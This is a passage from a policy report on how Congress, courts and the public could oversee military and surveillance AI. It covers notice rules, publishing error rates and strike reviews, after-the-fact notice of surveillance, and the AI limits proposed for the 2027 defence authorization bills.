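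The closest American precedent is the notice Congress receives within 48 hours after a raid aimed at a particular person. By comparison, three days' notice of an operation that might black out a city is a modest demand. But a leak about such an operation could do more damage than a leak about a raid, because a raid is usually over when Congress hears of it, while malicious software may sit in an enemy's network for months.

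An agency might also send a notice with almost no information. The committee could therefore privately question the staff who reviewed the operation, since officials find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than in writing. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this. They also cite political scientists who expect legislators to avoid such inspections because of the work involved.

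A more serious weakness is that the duty, as first described, begins only after the government has established internally who commanded the operation. Officials could avoid giving notice by never establishing this. The paper's solution is to start the duty when officials approve the operation, a step they can't skip.

The paper supports its case with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010. It states that no congressional committee was briefed beforehand. This claim is hard to verify from public sources, because any briefing would also have been secret.

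The scheme doesn't cover software like Maven. One notice per target would have overwhelmed Congress during the war with Iran. Notifying Congress of each major new version or new kind of use would be more practical, and a committee would know when to ask for new test results.

### Deeks's remedies

Deeks would start with a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action. If Congress can't agree on that, her essay in Just Security proposes reporting requirements or a joint committee on AI, whose permanent staff would give members the expert help that Senator Rockefeller lacked in 2003. She would also have several executive branch agencies review risky AI tools together before anyone uses them, as the Obama and Biden administrations did with targeted killings.

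She also calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in decisions, how it keeps predictive software within international law and how it trains operators to resist automation bias. Patel warns that such explanations might be boilerplate. A simple test is whether they include claims specific enough for an inspector to disprove, such as "no operator reviews more than 20 targets an hour", rather than only vague ones such as "operators receive appropriate training".

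Declassified rulings of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance are an encouraging precedent. Congress required the government to review the court's important opinions for release, and Patel writes that even the redacted versions have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. She suggests reviewing opinions on AI for release too. Legal interpretations seldom reveal whether a particular phone is tapped, so publishing them would do little to help an adversary. Americans would benefit most, because the court's rules on handling messages mainly protect them.

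Deeks also hopes that allies will restrain the United States, which needs their bases and intelligence. Pressure from allies might help foreigners more than her proposals for Congress would. But an ally bargaining over its own bases may have little interest in speaking for Iraqis.

### Publishing the rules and the error rates

A government could publish how often a system is wrong without revealing any operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition software from many companies and publishes error rates under each company's name, including differences by race and sex. Police still use the software even though criminals can read the error rates as easily as police can.

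Surveillance agencies could disclose results from the field. Border Patrol has good reason to hide which routes its algorithm flags, but much less reason to hide how many flagged drivers its officers stopped and how many of those drivers were carrying anything illegal. New York's police recorded such outcomes for 4.4 million street stops, about 88% of which led to no arrest or summons. In 2013 a judge used these records to find the practice unconstitutional.

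Disclosing military error rates requires more care. Just Security reports that Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks fell to 30% in snowfall in early tests. An enemy could use a current figure like that to decide when to move its tanks. The Pentagon could instead publish an average false-positive rate for each broad type of target, or only whether the system did at least as well as trained analysts. It could give the full results to overseers with security clearance. Neither the public nor an enemy could tell from the average which conditions make the system least accurate, so the overseers would have to make sure commanders knew.

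### Publishing strike reviews after a delay

On 3 October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Less than seven months later, while it was still fighting in Afghanistan, the US military published a redacted investigation of more than 3,000 pages. The investigation showed how the crew had confused the hospital with another building. More than nine months after the attack in Minab, the Pentagon has published nothing comparable about it.

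Congress could make publication of reviews the default, for example within six months of any strike that probably killed civilians. To delay publication, a senior official would have to give the defence committees a written reason and renew it regularly. When AI was involved, the review could state whether software had proposed the target, what evidence the officer saw and how long the officer had to check it. By the time the review was published, the strike's location would be public and the software would probably have changed, so an enemy would learn much less than on the day of the strike.

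This proposal would do the most for families like al-Rawi's, who could at least find out whether anyone had made a mistake. But the military would still decide which reported deaths were probable enough to review. It might also stop writing candid reviews if it had to publish them, which is a reason to let investigators withhold the names of junior staff.

### Telling people after surveillance ends

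American law already requires that people be told about ordinary criminal wiretaps afterwards. A judge must ensure that those named in the order are notified within 90 days after the tap ends, unless there is good cause to wait. German intelligence agencies must also notify many targets afterwards, though they can delay notice, or sometimes withhold it permanently, if it would endanger their work.

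Applying the rule to bulk data is harder. A search of bought location data may return a thousand phones without their owners' names, and an agency that identified the owners to notify them would invade their privacy further. Berlin avoided this problem in 2018 by letting people register their phone numbers with the city. If police had collected a registered number in a search of phone-mast records, its owner would receive a text message once the investigation no longer required secrecy.

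ATF could take the simpler step of publishing the time and area of each Webloc search after the case closed. Anyone who had been there with a phone would then know that the search might have included them, which could also help them establish standing to sue. Open cases would have to stay off the list because a criminal might learn that agents had looked in the right place. Foreign intelligence agencies would need much broader exceptions, so most of the people they watch abroad would probably still learn nothing.

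### The bills of 2026

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, several senators proposed legal limits on military AI. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, summarises a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States in certain ways, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses and notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Schiff's would require detailed records of how the military chose its targets and would protect whistleblowers, Gizmodo reports.

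The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of these bills into its version of the 2027 defence authorization act in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would have to let operators intervene in or stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Read strictly, the first requirement could rule out a drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator. The record-keeping requirement might have prevented Central Command from answering that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to a strike.

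The Senate version also includes Slotkin's three prohibitions. Just Security considers them stronger than in her own bill, which let the defence secretary waive the prohibition on autonomous weapons. But that waiver required evidence that the weapon made no more errors than a trained person, so dropping it also seems to remove the clearest accuracy standard in the proposals.

The committee's bill would create a central record of failures and near misses. Just Security objects that most of the proposals track technical faults and few specifically require monitoring harm to civilians. The strike in Barisha, for example, might not appear in such a record, because the software did not malfunction. The bills also give the families of the dead no right to see anything.

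The House version would at least partly close the gap that lets Maven avoid senior review. It would make the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons directive to software that recommends targets or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". William Bender, a retired general, supports oversight but worries that the Pentagon will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. The Pentagon would still write the details, so the new rules could be as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

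People under domestic surveillance would gain less. The Arms Control Association finds the Senate text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills. These limits also apply only to the Pentagon, so they would not stop ICE or a police department from searching the same purchased data.

The bills stalled over issues other than AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on 14 July because of the war with Iran, even though some of them had written its limits on AI. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a vote of 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed to begin debate. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), under a rule that tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House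 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare the House bill only with the Senate committee's draft.

No final act seems to be public as of early December. Negotiators could still agree on one this month, but any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Even an enacted provision may achieve little without staff to carry it out. Congress used an earlier defence act to create a steering committee on the future of AI, but LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the committee received no dedicated staff or budget.
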